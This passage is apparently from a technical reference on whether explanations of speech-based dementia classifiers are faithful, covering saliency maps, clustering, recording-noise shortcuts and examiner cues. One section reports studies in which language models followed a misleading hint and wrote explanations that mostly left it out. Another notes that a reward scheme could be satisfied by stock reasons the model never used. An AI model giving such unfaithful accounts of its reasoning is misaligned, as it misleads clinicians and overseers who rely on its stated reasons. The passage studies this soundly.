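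Where English uses "the", Bengali adds an ending to the noun, so "din" is "day" and "dinta" is "the day". A program that counts separate determiners would find no equivalent of "the" in a healthy Bengali speaker's transcript, and a classifier trained on English might treat its absence as a sign of dementia.

Pronouns are no easier to compare. Bengali speakers can leave out the subject when the context makes it clear. One participant in *Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease* introduced a boy named Freddy, then said a sentence that translates as "Deeply loved his two pets", with no word for "he". Patients in that study used fewer pronouns than controls, the reverse of the usual English pattern, but there were only six patients, so it is hard to conclude more.

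Dutta, Mello and colleagues (2024), in *Universal and Language-Specific Connected Speech Characteristics of Bilingual Speakers with Alzheimer's Disease*, studied two patients who spoke both Bengali and English and found reduced pronoun use only in Bengali. The same patients told the same story in both languages, so differences in age, schooling or severity are unlikely to explain the contrast, but two patients is a very small sample.

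Function word patterns can differ even between languages that have articles. Lindsay and colleagues found that a higher share of auxiliary verbs was associated with being healthy in English but with Alzheimer's disease in French. One possible explanation is the shift from "is drying" towards the past tense that Kurdi found in English-speaking patients. "She is drying" contains an auxiliary and "she dried" doesn't. In French, the present tense "elle essuie" has no auxiliary, but the usual spoken past, "elle a essuyé", has one. The same shift in tense would therefore lower the number of auxiliaries in English and raise it in French.

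German adds a further complication, because "der" can mean "the" or, used alone, something like "he" or "that one". *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Dementia* found no difference in the overall balance of nouns and pronouns between people who later developed dementia and controls (p = 0.93). Those who later developed dementia did use more pronouns like "der" and fewer indefinite ones, such as the German for "someone". The analysis used 350 pronouns from each speaker and 2,100 from each group, so each group had only six speakers. It also counted every pronoun as independent evidence, so its small p-values make the difference look more certain than it is.

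### Which measures have a clinical rationale?

The balance between nouns and third-person pronouns has the clearest rationale in English. Word-finding trouble would be expected to change it, the difference appears in people matched for age and sex, and conversation studies offer some support. Checking whether each "he" or "it" clearly refers to someone or something would improve the measure, because healthy people also use pronouns often. In Bengali, the same measure would need different norms and probably a different explanation.

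The rate of "the" is harder to defend as a marker. It probably depends largely on how many nouns a person uses and whether the task asks them to name things. To find out whether "the" adds any information, researchers could compare patients and controls who use the same number of nouns in the same task, and count how many of those nouns have an article where English requires one. The case for auxiliary verbs is weaker, since their use depends heavily on tense and on the language.

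The overall share of function words is the least informative measure because it combines pronouns, which may rise, with determiners, which may fall. Some newer systems separate them, at least partly. *NarraSpace* (2026) gives its classifier the share of pronouns, the ratio of pronouns to nouns, and the share of content words, which falls as the share of function words rises.

A classifier with separate inputs for "the" and for nouns won't necessarily use the one with the better rationale. In picture descriptions, the two rise and fall together, so a training algorithm can get nearly the same accuracy by putting the weight on either. A classifier could therefore detect a real loss of nouns through a drop in "the", and then mislabel a healthy woman who says "the" less often because she is talking about "my daughter".

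## What can saliency maps and clusters show, and what do they miss?

Saliency maps and activation clustering, the two methods used in the 2018 study, can help interpret a network with too many weights to read individually. But their explanations can seem plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the model used. For example, a map that highlights "uh" and "um" will look right to anyone who knows the clinical literature, even if the network made little use of those words.

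### How a saliency map gets its colours

Karlekar and colleagues used first-derivative saliency. This method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly:

saliency of word i = size of ∂(score) / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i. The gradient has one value for each number in the embedding, so software has to reduce these values to one before colouring the word. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the gradient for "uh" is (0.3, −0.4). Its size is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Averaging the two values instead would give −0.05 and make "uh" look unimportant, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel.

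The 2018 maps didn't show whether a word pushed the score towards dementia or away from it, because they used only the size of the gradient, which is never negative. One method that gives a direction, called gradient × input, multiplies each gradient value by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

Gradients are also limited because they measure only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a classifier adds one point to the dementia score for the first filler and nothing for any others. If an utterance contains "uh" twice, slightly changing either one doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and both look pale on the saliency map, even though removing both would lower the score by a point.

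Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually the same text with every word blanked out, and changing it gradually into the real text:

attribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for word i on the way from b to x)

The baseline embedding is bᵢ, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the example, the gradient is 1 until halfway, when the two fillers together amount to one whole filler, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each "uh" gets half a point. The attributions of all the words add up to the real score minus the baseline score.

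SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. It hides all the words, reveals them one at a time in some order, and records how much the score changes when each word appears:

SHAP value of word i = average over all orders of (score just after revealing i − score just before)

The "uh" that comes first adds the point. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each again gets 0.5. Deleting either "uh" alone would have made it seem not to matter, because the other would still be there.

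An utterance of 18 words has 262,144 possible combinations of hidden and visible words, so in practice SHAP software tests only some of them. One version, Partition SHAP, hides and reveals neighbouring words in groups.

### Where does length go?

Suppose a classifier uses this formula, in which fillers count as words and a positive score means dementia:

score = 1.2 − 0.1 × words + 0.8 × fillers − 0.3 × determiners

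An utterance of 18 words with 2 fillers and 4 determiners scores 1.2 − 1.8 + 1.6 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it "control". Length contributes most, at −1.8, but a word-by-word map spreads that over 18 words, at −0.1 each. A filler therefore gets 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7, a determiner gets −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 and any other word gets −0.1. The reader sees two bright fillers, four fainter determiners and twelve pale words, and will probably conclude that the fillers mattered most.

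A saliency map can leave out the effect of length entirely if the software blanks words out instead of removing them. The blanked utterance still has 18 positions, so its score already includes the −1.8 for length before the software restores any words.

| | Software removes words | Software blanks words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Each of 2 fillers | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Each of 4 determiners | −0.4 | −0.3 |
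| Each of 12 other words | −0.1 | 0 |
| Final score | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The map in the right-hand column would look exactly the same for a classifier that ignored length and simply started from −0.6. Integrated Gradients usually works this way, because its formula pairs every word with a blank. First-derivative saliency has the same problem, since changing a word's embedding doesn't change the number of words. (Some networks skip blank positions, and then part of the length effect can return.)

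*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many tests of these methods replace words with a baseline to keep the length stable. That is sensible for studying individual words, but it leaves the effect of length untested.

A heat map alone therefore can't establish that a classifier relies on length. To test this, a researcher would have to change the length and run the classifier again. In the example, adding ten ordinary words would lower the score from −0.2 to −1.2. With a real network, the added words would also change the meaning, so the researcher would need to try several kinds of padding.

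Other cues that belong to the whole utterance, such as the variety of its vocabulary or the order in which the speaker mentions things, have the same problem. Rare words can also look too pale because language models often split them into pieces. *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations, points out that this dilutes the score of each piece. For example, a model may split "overspilling" but will probably keep "uh" whole.

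### Do the methods find a shortcut that is known to be there?

For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews and online comments by inserting made-up words that determined the label. They then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts. These networks classified almost every altered test text correctly, while networks trained only on the original texts got half of them right, the same as guessing. The networks trained on the mixture were therefore clearly using the planted words to classify the altered texts, so a faithful saliency map should rank those words first.

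The table shows what share of the top-ranked words were planted, for film reviews of about 20 words. The planted shortcut was either a single word or a pair of words whose order determined the label.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
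| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

No method was best for both networks. The Integrated Gradients figures also depend on the baseline. The figure for a single word in BERT fell from 71% to 29% when the baseline used zeros instead of the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word.

The 2018 network ended in an LSTM, and its saliency maps came from gradients. When Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM, gradient size identified a single planted word in most film reviews but only 37% of the time in online comments. When they planted an ordered pair of words, it typically identified one of the two. An "and" that matters only at the start of an utterance is more like the ordered pair than the single word. The 2018 network also had convolutional layers, so its maps may have been better or worse than these results suggest.

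Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but a researcher studying a dementia classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, and confirmed that the networks used it by adding the cue to other images and checking that the label changed. The saliency maps could reveal a visible tag if the researcher knew about it and examined images that contained it. They were less effective for a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use.

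The team also asked about 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Half of them had trained a machine learning model, and some were told that there might be planted cues. None of the explanation methods helped the uninformed group detect the problem.

These were images, and a suspicious word in a transcript is easier to spot than a faint blur in an X-ray. But utterance length and recording-room hiss are more like the blur than the tag, because they have no particular location.

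### What does a cluster of utterances mean?

Activation clustering begins by running every utterance through the network and recording the activity of each artificial neuron. Each utterance becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron, and utterances that the network represents similarly are close together.

The k-means algorithm then divides the points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

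Suppose there are only two neurons. "Okay" produces (0.9, 0.1), "yes" produces (0.8, 0.2), "she's drying the dishes" produces (0.2, 0.9) and "the boy is taking the cookies" produces (0.1, 0.7). With k = 2, the two short answers form a group centred on (0.85, 0.15) and the two descriptions form another centred on (0.15, 0.8). The researcher then reads the utterances in each group and, as Karlekar and colleagues did, counts their parts of speech.

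The researcher has to decide what the utterances in each group have in common. These two groups differ in length, share of nouns and whether they describe the picture. K-means also ignores the diagnosis and the classifier's score, so the groups can reflect a difference in the network's internal representations that doesn't affect its classifications. It returns k groups even if the points form a single uniform cloud.

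The share of a cluster's utterances that come from patients can overstate how typical the cluster is of Alzheimer's speech, because patients produced 80% of all utterances in the 2018 data. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 utterances, 900 of them from patients. Even 1,000 utterances chosen at random would include about 800 from patients. Comparing rates corrects for this imbalance. The 900 are 7.9% of the patients' 11,458 utterances, and the other 100 are 3.4% of the controls' 2,904. If both groups had produced equally many utterances, about 70% of the cluster would have come from patients, which is still more than half but well below 90%.

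Accounting for the tasks could reverse this result and make the cluster slightly more typical of healthy speech. Suppose 800 of the 900 patient utterances in the cluster came from tasks that only patients did, such as naming animals. That leaves 100 picture-description utterances from each group. By the rough estimate given earlier, patients produced about 3,700 such utterances in total, so the cluster would contain 2.7% of theirs and 3.4% of the controls'.

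A researcher should also count how many people contributed to a cluster. A hundred examples of "okay" could come from 80 patients or from three who say it constantly, and only the first case would be evidence about patients in general. When comparing the cluster with others, the researcher should use utterances of similar length, because a two-word answer has little room for a determiner or a participle, whatever the speaker's health.

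Finally, the cluster should still appear after small changes to the procedure. The researcher can restart k-means from different centres, try other values of k, and retrain the network with different random seeds. Two utterances that share a cluster in one run should usually share one in the others. A group that appears only once may be a product of the starting positions.

### Clustering the explanations

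A researcher could also cluster the saliency maps themselves, by recording the share of each map's total that falls on fillers, determiners, nouns and so on, then running k-means on those shares. This would group utterances whose scores were affected by similar kinds of words, even if the network represented the utterances differently.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work on images that clustered saliency maps to find shortcuts nobody had specified beforehand. It also notes that the method had no statistical test across the whole dataset. For transcripts, another problem is that clustering can't recover what the maps leave out, so if every map misses utterance length, the clusters will miss it too.

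*MEMOR-E* instead groups its maps by hand. The project trained classifiers on Pitt transcripts, applied Integrated Gradients and added up the attributions for each kind of word. Fillers made up 6.4% of patients' tokens and received 4.2% of the attribution, compared with 5.0% and 2.5% for controls. Pronouns were more common among controls (4.2% of tokens against 3.4%) and also received a larger share of the attribution in their transcripts (4.5% against 2.7%).

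The paper argues that the classifier has learned genuine rather than spurious patterns because attribution follows frequency, but a shortcut would produce the same agreement. A cue has to be more common in one group before a network can exploit it. If controls said "Pittsburgh" more often, a classifier could give the word more weight in their transcripts, but that would not make it a sign of health.

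The paper also presents it as reassuring that about 70% of the attribution falls on content words, but these include "cookie" and "stool", which reflect the task as much as the speaker. The classifiers were 79% accurate on the picture descriptions, where the controls were real people, and 100% accurate on the three tasks for which a language model wrote the controls' answers. The paper attributes the perfect scores to artefacts of the generated text. A saliency map of a transcript from those three tasks would still highlight ordinary words, because signs that a machine wrote the text could be spread over all of them.

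### Testing the maps of a dementia classifier

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, went further and tested whether the highlighted words mattered. They compared three versions of BERT, all trained on the 108 ADReSS training transcripts and 105 conversations from another collection:

- One received only the transcript and classified it in the usual way.
- One received the transcript inside a prompt that ended "Patient has diagnosis", followed by a blank, but still classified it in the usual way.
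- One received the same prompt and had to fill the blank with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia".

Each version was trained five times with different random seeds and tested on the 48 ADReSS test speakers. The fill-in version averaged 0.83 on both accuracy and macro-F1. The other two averaged 0.81 on accuracy, a difference of about one speaker. The transcript-only version had the highest AUC, at 0.89 against 0.88 for the fill-in version.

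The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover the diagnosis from the fill-in network's internal activity at the blank. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.47 when they shuffled the diagnoses. The activity at the blank therefore contains information related to the diagnosis, but this result doesn't show which words that information came from.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied Integrated Gradients and averaged the results for each of the 163 words that occurred often enough. These are some of the strongest averages.

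| Towards dementia | Average | Away from dementia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | +0.25 | okay | −0.52 |
| out | +0.18 | lid | −0.14 |
| something | +0.18 | guess | −0.11 |
| anything | +0.13 | cabinets | −0.10 |
| cookies | +0.11 | curtains | −0.10 |
| well | +0.07 | uh | −0.08 |

Most of the words refer to things in the picture or are general conversational words. "Xx", probably left over from a transcriber's mark for unintelligible speech, also counted against dementia (−0.07). "Something" and "anything" could be signs of vagueness, but there is no obvious clinical reason for "reach" to come first.

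The most surprising result is for "uh". Patients in the ADReSS training data said it more often than controls, yet it counted slightly against dementia, fairly consistently across the five training runs. "Okay" was the strongest sign of health, although its value varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.37). In contrast, the 2018 study found "okay" in a cluster of short answers that the team associated with Alzheimer's disease.

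The choice of method changed the results too. Partition SHAP highlighted the same broad types of word as Integrated Gradients, but the two agreed on the direction of only 11 of the 20 strongest words, when chance would give about 10. For example, "cookies" pushed the prediction towards dementia with one method and away from it with the other. The researchers ran SHAP on only one of the five trained networks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between networks.

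In the SHAP results, "dry" and "reach" counted towards dementia while "drying" and "reaching" counted away from it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde take this as a warning against interpreting the direction of single words, and the poor agreement between the methods supports them. But the difference may reflect a real pattern. "Standing" and "getting" also counted away from dementia, as did "laughing" and "washing" with Integrated Gradients, and Kurdi found that controls in the same data were more likely to use forms like "is drying". However, the detached fragment "ing" counted towards dementia. We can't tell from a list of single words whether the network uses the verb form.

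The main test masked the words with the highest attributions. If those words support a dementia label, masking them should lower the predicted probability of dementia, and restoring them should raise it. The table gives the average effect in percentage points for the top 5%, 20% and 50% of words. A faithful map would produce positive numbers.

| Version of BERT | Test | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
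| Fill-in | masking | +0.8 | +0.6 | −3.2 |
| Fill-in | restoring | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Transcript only | masking | +2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Transcript only | restoring | +3.7 | +8.1 | +12.2 |
| Prompt, usual classification | masking | +3.0 | +4.3 | +2.6 |
| Prompt, usual classification | restoring | +2.8 | +7.9 | +12.3 |

For the fill-in version, masking the most highlighted words made almost no difference, and restoring words that supposedly indicated dementia made the model less likely to predict it. The most accurate version therefore had the least faithful maps. The prompt can't fully explain this, because the version that received the same prompt but classified in the usual way behaved much more like the transcript-only version.

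Even for the other two versions, the effects of masking were small and varied between training runs by about as much as their average size. If the paper's definitions are taken literally, restoring words exactly reverses masking them, so the two tests should give equal results. The results differ, so the restoring test presumably started from a text with more words hidden.

When the researchers ranked words by the strength of their attribution in either direction, masking had a much larger effect. Hiding the top half raised the predicted probability of dementia by 18 points in the fill-in version and by 33 and 39 points in the others. The maps may be better at finding words that support a healthy label, or a description may look like a patient's when its most informative words are missing. Masking the same number of random words would help distinguish between these explanations.

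A text with half its words masked is also unlike anything in the training data, as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde acknowledge, so the networks may respond to it erratically. *ICE* found that faithfulness scores depended on the model, the language, the dataset and how words were removed, and ranged from 12% to 83% in its multilingual tests. A single deletion test is better evidence than a map alone, but it does not settle how faithful the method is.

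### Changing one pause

In an earlier study, *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection Using Adversarial Learning*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2021) edited the input directly rather than using saliency maps. Their classifier turned recordings into text and marked the pauses with punctuation. For each test transcript, they tried adding, deleting or replacing a single punctuation mark and kept the change that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct answer.

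One such change per transcript cut average accuracy from 82–83% to 70–72%. In the version of the classifier that marked only long pauses, 357 of the 360 changes that moved controls towards "dementia" added a pause, and 242 of the 332 that moved patients towards "healthy" deleted one. These results show that the classifier's answers depended on pauses, which a saliency map can only suggest.

Zhu and colleagues then looked at where the most effective changes occurred. They were often between "is" and another verb, as in "mother is … washing dishes". In the training data, only patients paused for long there. Such a pause could be a sign of trouble finding the verb, but with so few speakers, the network could also have learned a coincidence. Other sensitive places were unrelated to the patient's language. Some were in the interviewer's speech ("the picture … tell me"), and others were beside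 recognition errors such as "othing tote".

The researchers searched for the most damaging change, so the drop in accuracy shows how fragile the classifier was, but not how much it normally relied on pauses. A random extra pause would probably reduce accuracy far less.

### Models that write reasons for their diagnosis

Newer systems use large language models that can explain a diagnosis in sentences. A clinician may find an explanation such as "frequent pauses and vague references" much easier to use than a coloured transcript. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may describe cues that had no effect on the diagnosis.

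Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADReasoner*, trained a model to write out its reasoning about a recording before giving a label. To create examples of good reasoning, they measured 12 cues in each recording, including pause rate, narrative length and semantic coherence. They then prompted GPT-5.4 to write the reasoning from these measurements and the speaker's age, sex, transcript and diagnosis, so the prompt already contained the answer that the reasoning was meant to reach.

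During further training, the model was rewarded for giving the right label, writing reasoning similar to the reference, mentioning the same cues and giving reasons that supported its label. A model could earn all of these rewards without using the cues it mentions. For example, it could recognise patients by some hidden feature of the recording and then write a standard paragraph about pauses.

The resulting model was 81% accurate on 109 Pitt recordings. A separate classifier scored how well the model's reasons supported its labels, with an average of 91%, and five human reviewers gave the reasons an average of 4.15 out of 5. On two other datasets, macro-F1 fell from 81% to 66%, but the reviewers' rating fell only to 4.02. The reviewers rated a small sample, and a wrong diagnosis can come with accurate observations. Still, the quality of the writing seems to give little indication that the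 diagnosis has become less reliable.

These measures cover the accuracy of the label and the quality, completeness and consistency of the reasons. To measure faithfulness, Liu and colleagues would need to change a cue in the recording, for example by shortening the pauses, and check whether both the reasons and the diagnosis changed to match.

Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, also showed the correct diagnosis to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that wrote their training examples. They told Gemini, "Your task is not to classify from scratch", and asked it to explain why the given label was appropriate. As a check, they trained a classifier with these explanations as part of its input. On one dataset, it separated impaired from unimpaired people perfectly (AUC 100%). The team takes this as a sign that the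 explanations agree with the labels. The perfect score also suggests that the explanations reveal the labels, even though the team told Gemini not to mention them.

Written reasons didn't consistently help with classification either. On ADReSS, the team's method used the model's internal activity and its written reasons, and reached an AUC of 93.6%. A simpler system that combined BERT with audio from the recording reached 94.1%. On the other dataset, a small classifier trained on the internal activity reached 94.4% without the additional reasoning training and written reasons, and 91.3% with them.

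Wang and colleagues also report how "reliable" different kinds of evidence are, meaning how often the diagnosis is right when the model's explanation mentions that evidence. If the model mentions repetition in 20 explanations and gets 18 of those diagnoses right, repetition is 90% reliable. The figure would be the same if the model had based all 20 diagnoses on the length of the recording. The researchers warn against treating the model's reasons as faithful clinical explanations without further validation.

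*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness more directly, using medical exam questions. Three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) answered 100 questions and explained their reasoning. The researchers then hid the information behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases. The rest of the reasoning wasn't necessarily irrelevant, since a good diagnosis often has several independent reasons and some of the hidden facts may have been redundant.

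In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases. A dementia classifier could similarly be influenced by a referral letter that mentions suspected Alzheimer's disease, then produce a convincing explanation that cites the speaker's hesitations and omits the letter.

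*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each piece of information affected a model's answer with how important the model's explanation made it seem. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness, with a wide uncertainty range (0.18 to 0.77), and two more capable models scored lower. These models are now old, and exam questions differ from speech recordings, so the scores may not apply to current dementia classifiers.

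Researchers could easily test a model's explanations in the same way. If an explanation cites the repeated "the" in "the the cabinet door", a researcher can cut the extra word from the recording and run the model again. One unchanged diagnosis would prove little, because the other evidence in the recording might be enough to support it. But if the model kept citing repetition as a main reason, and removing the repetitions from hundreds of recordings hardly ever changed its scores, clinicians would have good reason to disregard that part of its explanations.

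## Which experiments show that a classifier depends on a shortcut?

A saliency map or written explanation is only a guess about what a classifier uses, but researchers can test the guess by changing the data. They can remove a cue from all the data and train a new classifier. If the new classifier does just as well, the cue wasn't necessary, though the original may still have used it. They can also keep the original classifier's weights fixed and edit only the recordings or transcripts it receives. If its scores change, it responds to whatever the researchers edited.

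### Taking out the speech

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) reported the near-perfect score from silence mentioned at the start of this reference. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) They trained wav2vec 2.0, a network that works directly from sound, on Pitt picture descriptions, using one recording per person. It reached 97.2% accuracy, suspiciously far above the 80.7% they got on ADReSS, a cleaned set of recordings from the same corpus.

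They then used the time stamps in the transcripts to cut out all the speech. They joined the remaining silences into one clip per person and trained the network on the first 35 seconds of each clip, which gave an accuracy of 98.9%. Then they reduced the steady background noise, evened out the volume and trained the network again. For comparison, they did the same with Mandarin descriptions of the same picture.

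| Data | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |

The 63.1% accuracy on cleaned silence is probably no better than always answering "patient", which would be about 63% accurate because the Pitt recordings came from 168 patients and 99 controls. ADReSSo has nearly equal groups, so its 61.3% accuracy suggests that some trace of the recording conditions remained after the organisers' cleaning.

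The silence test shows only that the original recordings contain a cue that predicts the diagnosis. The drop from 97.2% to 82.0% on whole recordings is better evidence that the network used that cue. Cleaning could also have damaged the speech, but it barely affected the Mandarin results, so most of the 15-point drop probably came from losing a cue in the background noise or volume. A classifier that works from human transcripts, like the 2018 network, never receives this cue.

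Other networks that receive sound don't necessarily use the background noise. Sun and colleagues trained a different network on the original and the denoised Pitt recordings, and it did about equally well on both. The version trained on the originals also did best on the Lu corpus, a separate set of 56 Cookie Theft recordings (macro-F1 0.745), where Pitt's background noise shouldn't help. The network scored lower on Lu when the training and test recordings were both denoised with the same software. The comparison is rough with only 56 recordings, but it suggests that denoising can remove useful information along with the shortcut.

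Cleaning can also leave differences behind. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) describes classifiers trained on the non-speech parts of 158 ADReSSo recordings, which reached an average AUC of up to 0.66. One cause was the format of the files. Sixteen of the 77 control recordings had a constant bit rate (the amount of data per second), while every other recording had a variable one. A rule that used only the bit rate would rank those 16 controls correctly and tie on the rest:

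AUC = 16/77 + ½ × 61/77 ≈ 0.60

The bit rate could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 0.5 and 0.66. In a Chilean dataset, researchers recorded 16 of 21 patients at a low sampling rate, but only 2 of 18 controls. Even after the team converted every file to the low rate, classifiers using non-speech audio still reached an AUC of up to 0.75. Evening out the loudness and then reducing noise brought the AUC closer to chance.

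*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests training a classifier on silence to detect such problems. A good score is a clear warning, but a poor score doesn't rule them out, because some differences between recorders may be easier to detect in speech than in silence.

Silence can also carry signs of the disease. According to *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025), adding silent segments to the speech raised the AUC by 10% to 15%, probably because silence reflects hesitation. Given the Pitt result, background noise from the room or recorder is an equally good explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by filling every silence with the same artificial hiss without changing its length.

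Jouaiti and Ma found similar problems in recordings of people with depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria (trouble controlling the muscles used in speech). In the dysarthria data, 85% of recordings had no speech in the first second. Classification with one set of acoustic features reached an F1 score of 0.87 using only that second, compared with 0.72 using the full recording. However, the dataset has 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them would contain three people.

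Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, froze their classifiers and added noise or echo to ADReSSo recordings. In the most extreme comparison, noise changed 51% of the classifiers' labels and echo changed 8%. Noise also changed labels when the audio contained only the participant's speech. Noise levels in the original recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, so comparing the groups alone would not have revealed this sensitivity to noise.

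The 51% needs careful interpretation because a classifier that gave every noisy recording the same label would also change about half of its answers, and the loudest noise was as strong as the speech. Still, in 44 of 48 conditions, the noise or echo moved the network's internal activity towards or away from "dementia" more consistently than random changes of the same size did. The experiment shows that the classifiers are sensitive to noise, but not how much of their normal accuracy comes from noise.

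### The examiner's side of the conversation

Liu and colleagues also trained their network only on participants' speech, then tested it on the examiners' speech. The correct label was the diagnosis of the participant the examiner was talking to. Accuracy was 83.1% on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. An examiner's voice contains no symptoms of the participant's disease, so the network presumably used the room or the equipment, which were the same for both speakers.

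The paper doesn't say whether any of the test speech came from the same recordings as the training speech. If some did, the network could have recognised individual recordings without learning anything that patients' recordings have in common.

Examiners' words and behaviour can also reveal the diagnosis. Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained separate classifiers on each side of the ADReSSo conversations. The best classifiers were 82.5% accurate with the participant's speech, 77.8% with the examiner's and 85.5% with both.

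The best result for examiners came from sound alone, so it could again reflect recording conditions, as Pérez-Toro and colleagues acknowledge. The examiners' words alone were enough for 70.6% accuracy, which background noise can't easily explain. The published percentages fit a set containing all 87 patients in the training data but only 66 of the 79 controls. Always answering "patient" on that set would be 57% accurate. The recordings with no labelled examiner speech therefore seem to have come only from controls, so an examiner's silence would itself be a cue.

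*Is There Anything Else?* (2025) reports that examiners in the Pitt picture descriptions took an average of 6.1 turns with patients (standard deviation 4.5) and 3.2 with controls (1.8). If we treat these counts as normally distributed, the number of examiner turns alone would give an AUC of about 0.73, compared with about 0.58 for transcript length in ADReSS. In the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which used the same picture, examiners averaged 0.8 turns with both groups, for an AUC of about 0.51. That study's "dementia" group was defined by low scores on a word fluency test, not by a diagnosis, so its members may have needed less help.

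An examiner may speak more because the patient gets stuck, which is an indirect effect of the disease, or because the examiner already suspects dementia. In the second case, the classifier would seem to confirm the suspicion that led to the extra prompting.

Deleting the examiner's words from the transcript doesn't fully solve this problem, because the patient's answers to "Anything else?" remain. In the Pitt data, the link between pronoun use and dementia varied with the number of examiner turns. A fixed, recorded set of prompts would prevent the problem in new data.

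### Rewriting the words and keeping the meaning

Phelps and colleagues tried to remove utterance length, fillers and function words all at once. They had Llama 3.3, a large language model, rewrite every ADReSS transcript as a summary or as a "storyboard" of key scenes. They also turned the storyboards into pictures and had another model describe the pictures. For each version, they fine-tuned BERT to detect dementia and tested it on the 48 test speakers, repeating this ten times.

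| Version of the transcript | Macro-F1 | Patients correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.802 | 82% | 78% |
| One-sentence summary | 0.695 | 70% | 70% |
| Concise summary | 0.668 | 56% | 79% |
| Long summary | 0.702 | 60% | 82% |
| Storyboard | 0.694 | 72% | 68% |
| Description of a generated picture | 0.527 | 59% | 48% |

Phelps and colleagues call the differences for summaries and storyboards small and conclude that meaning alone is enough to detect Alzheimer's disease. But a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 is equivalent to misclassifying about five more of the 48 speakers, and removes a third of the improvement over guessing. Classification was significantly better with the original text than with any rewritten version (p < 0.01). That test compared training runs on the same 48 people, so it rules out luck in training as the explanation but doesn't show how large the drop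 would be for other patients.

The results were better on 139 Portuguese descriptions of a picture story, where storyboards scored 0.662, compared with 0.640 for a plain English translation. But only 23 of the speakers were patients, and storyboards helped the classifier recognise about two more of them.

The rewriting removed much of what it was meant to. For example, the large gap in pronouns per noun between patients and controls shrank to 0.23 against 0.21 in the long summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. The summaries may still reflect the length of the original, since a longer description gives Llama more to summarise, and Phelps and colleagues don't report summary lengths by group. The best evidence against this explanation is that the one-sentence summaries, which leave less room for differences in length, scored about as well as the long ones.

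The summaries could also preserve vagueness. Llama might summarise one description as "A boy takes something while water runs" and another as "A boy steals cookies while his mother ignores an overflowing sink." I'd count that as a difference in meaning, which the disease could plausibly cause. But Llama might also write "The speaker struggles to describe a kitchen", which would turn the fillers and repetitions into words that BERT could use. Counting phrases like "the speaker" in each group's summaries would be an easy way to check for this.

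Llama could also have reduced real differences between patients and controls. If it recognised the well-known Cookie Theft picture, it might have added a stool or a sink that the patient never mentioned.

*DiDOTS* (2024) describes a method for rewriting text to hide signs of dementia. Its strongest version lowered the average F1 score on ADReSS from 0.65 to 0.43, but the rewritten text had a similarity of only 0.62 to the original meaning (1 would be identical). Phelps and colleagues' summaries had comparable similarity scores, from 0.59 to 0.67, but remained useful for classification. A general similarity score is therefore a poor guide to whether clinically important meaning has survived.

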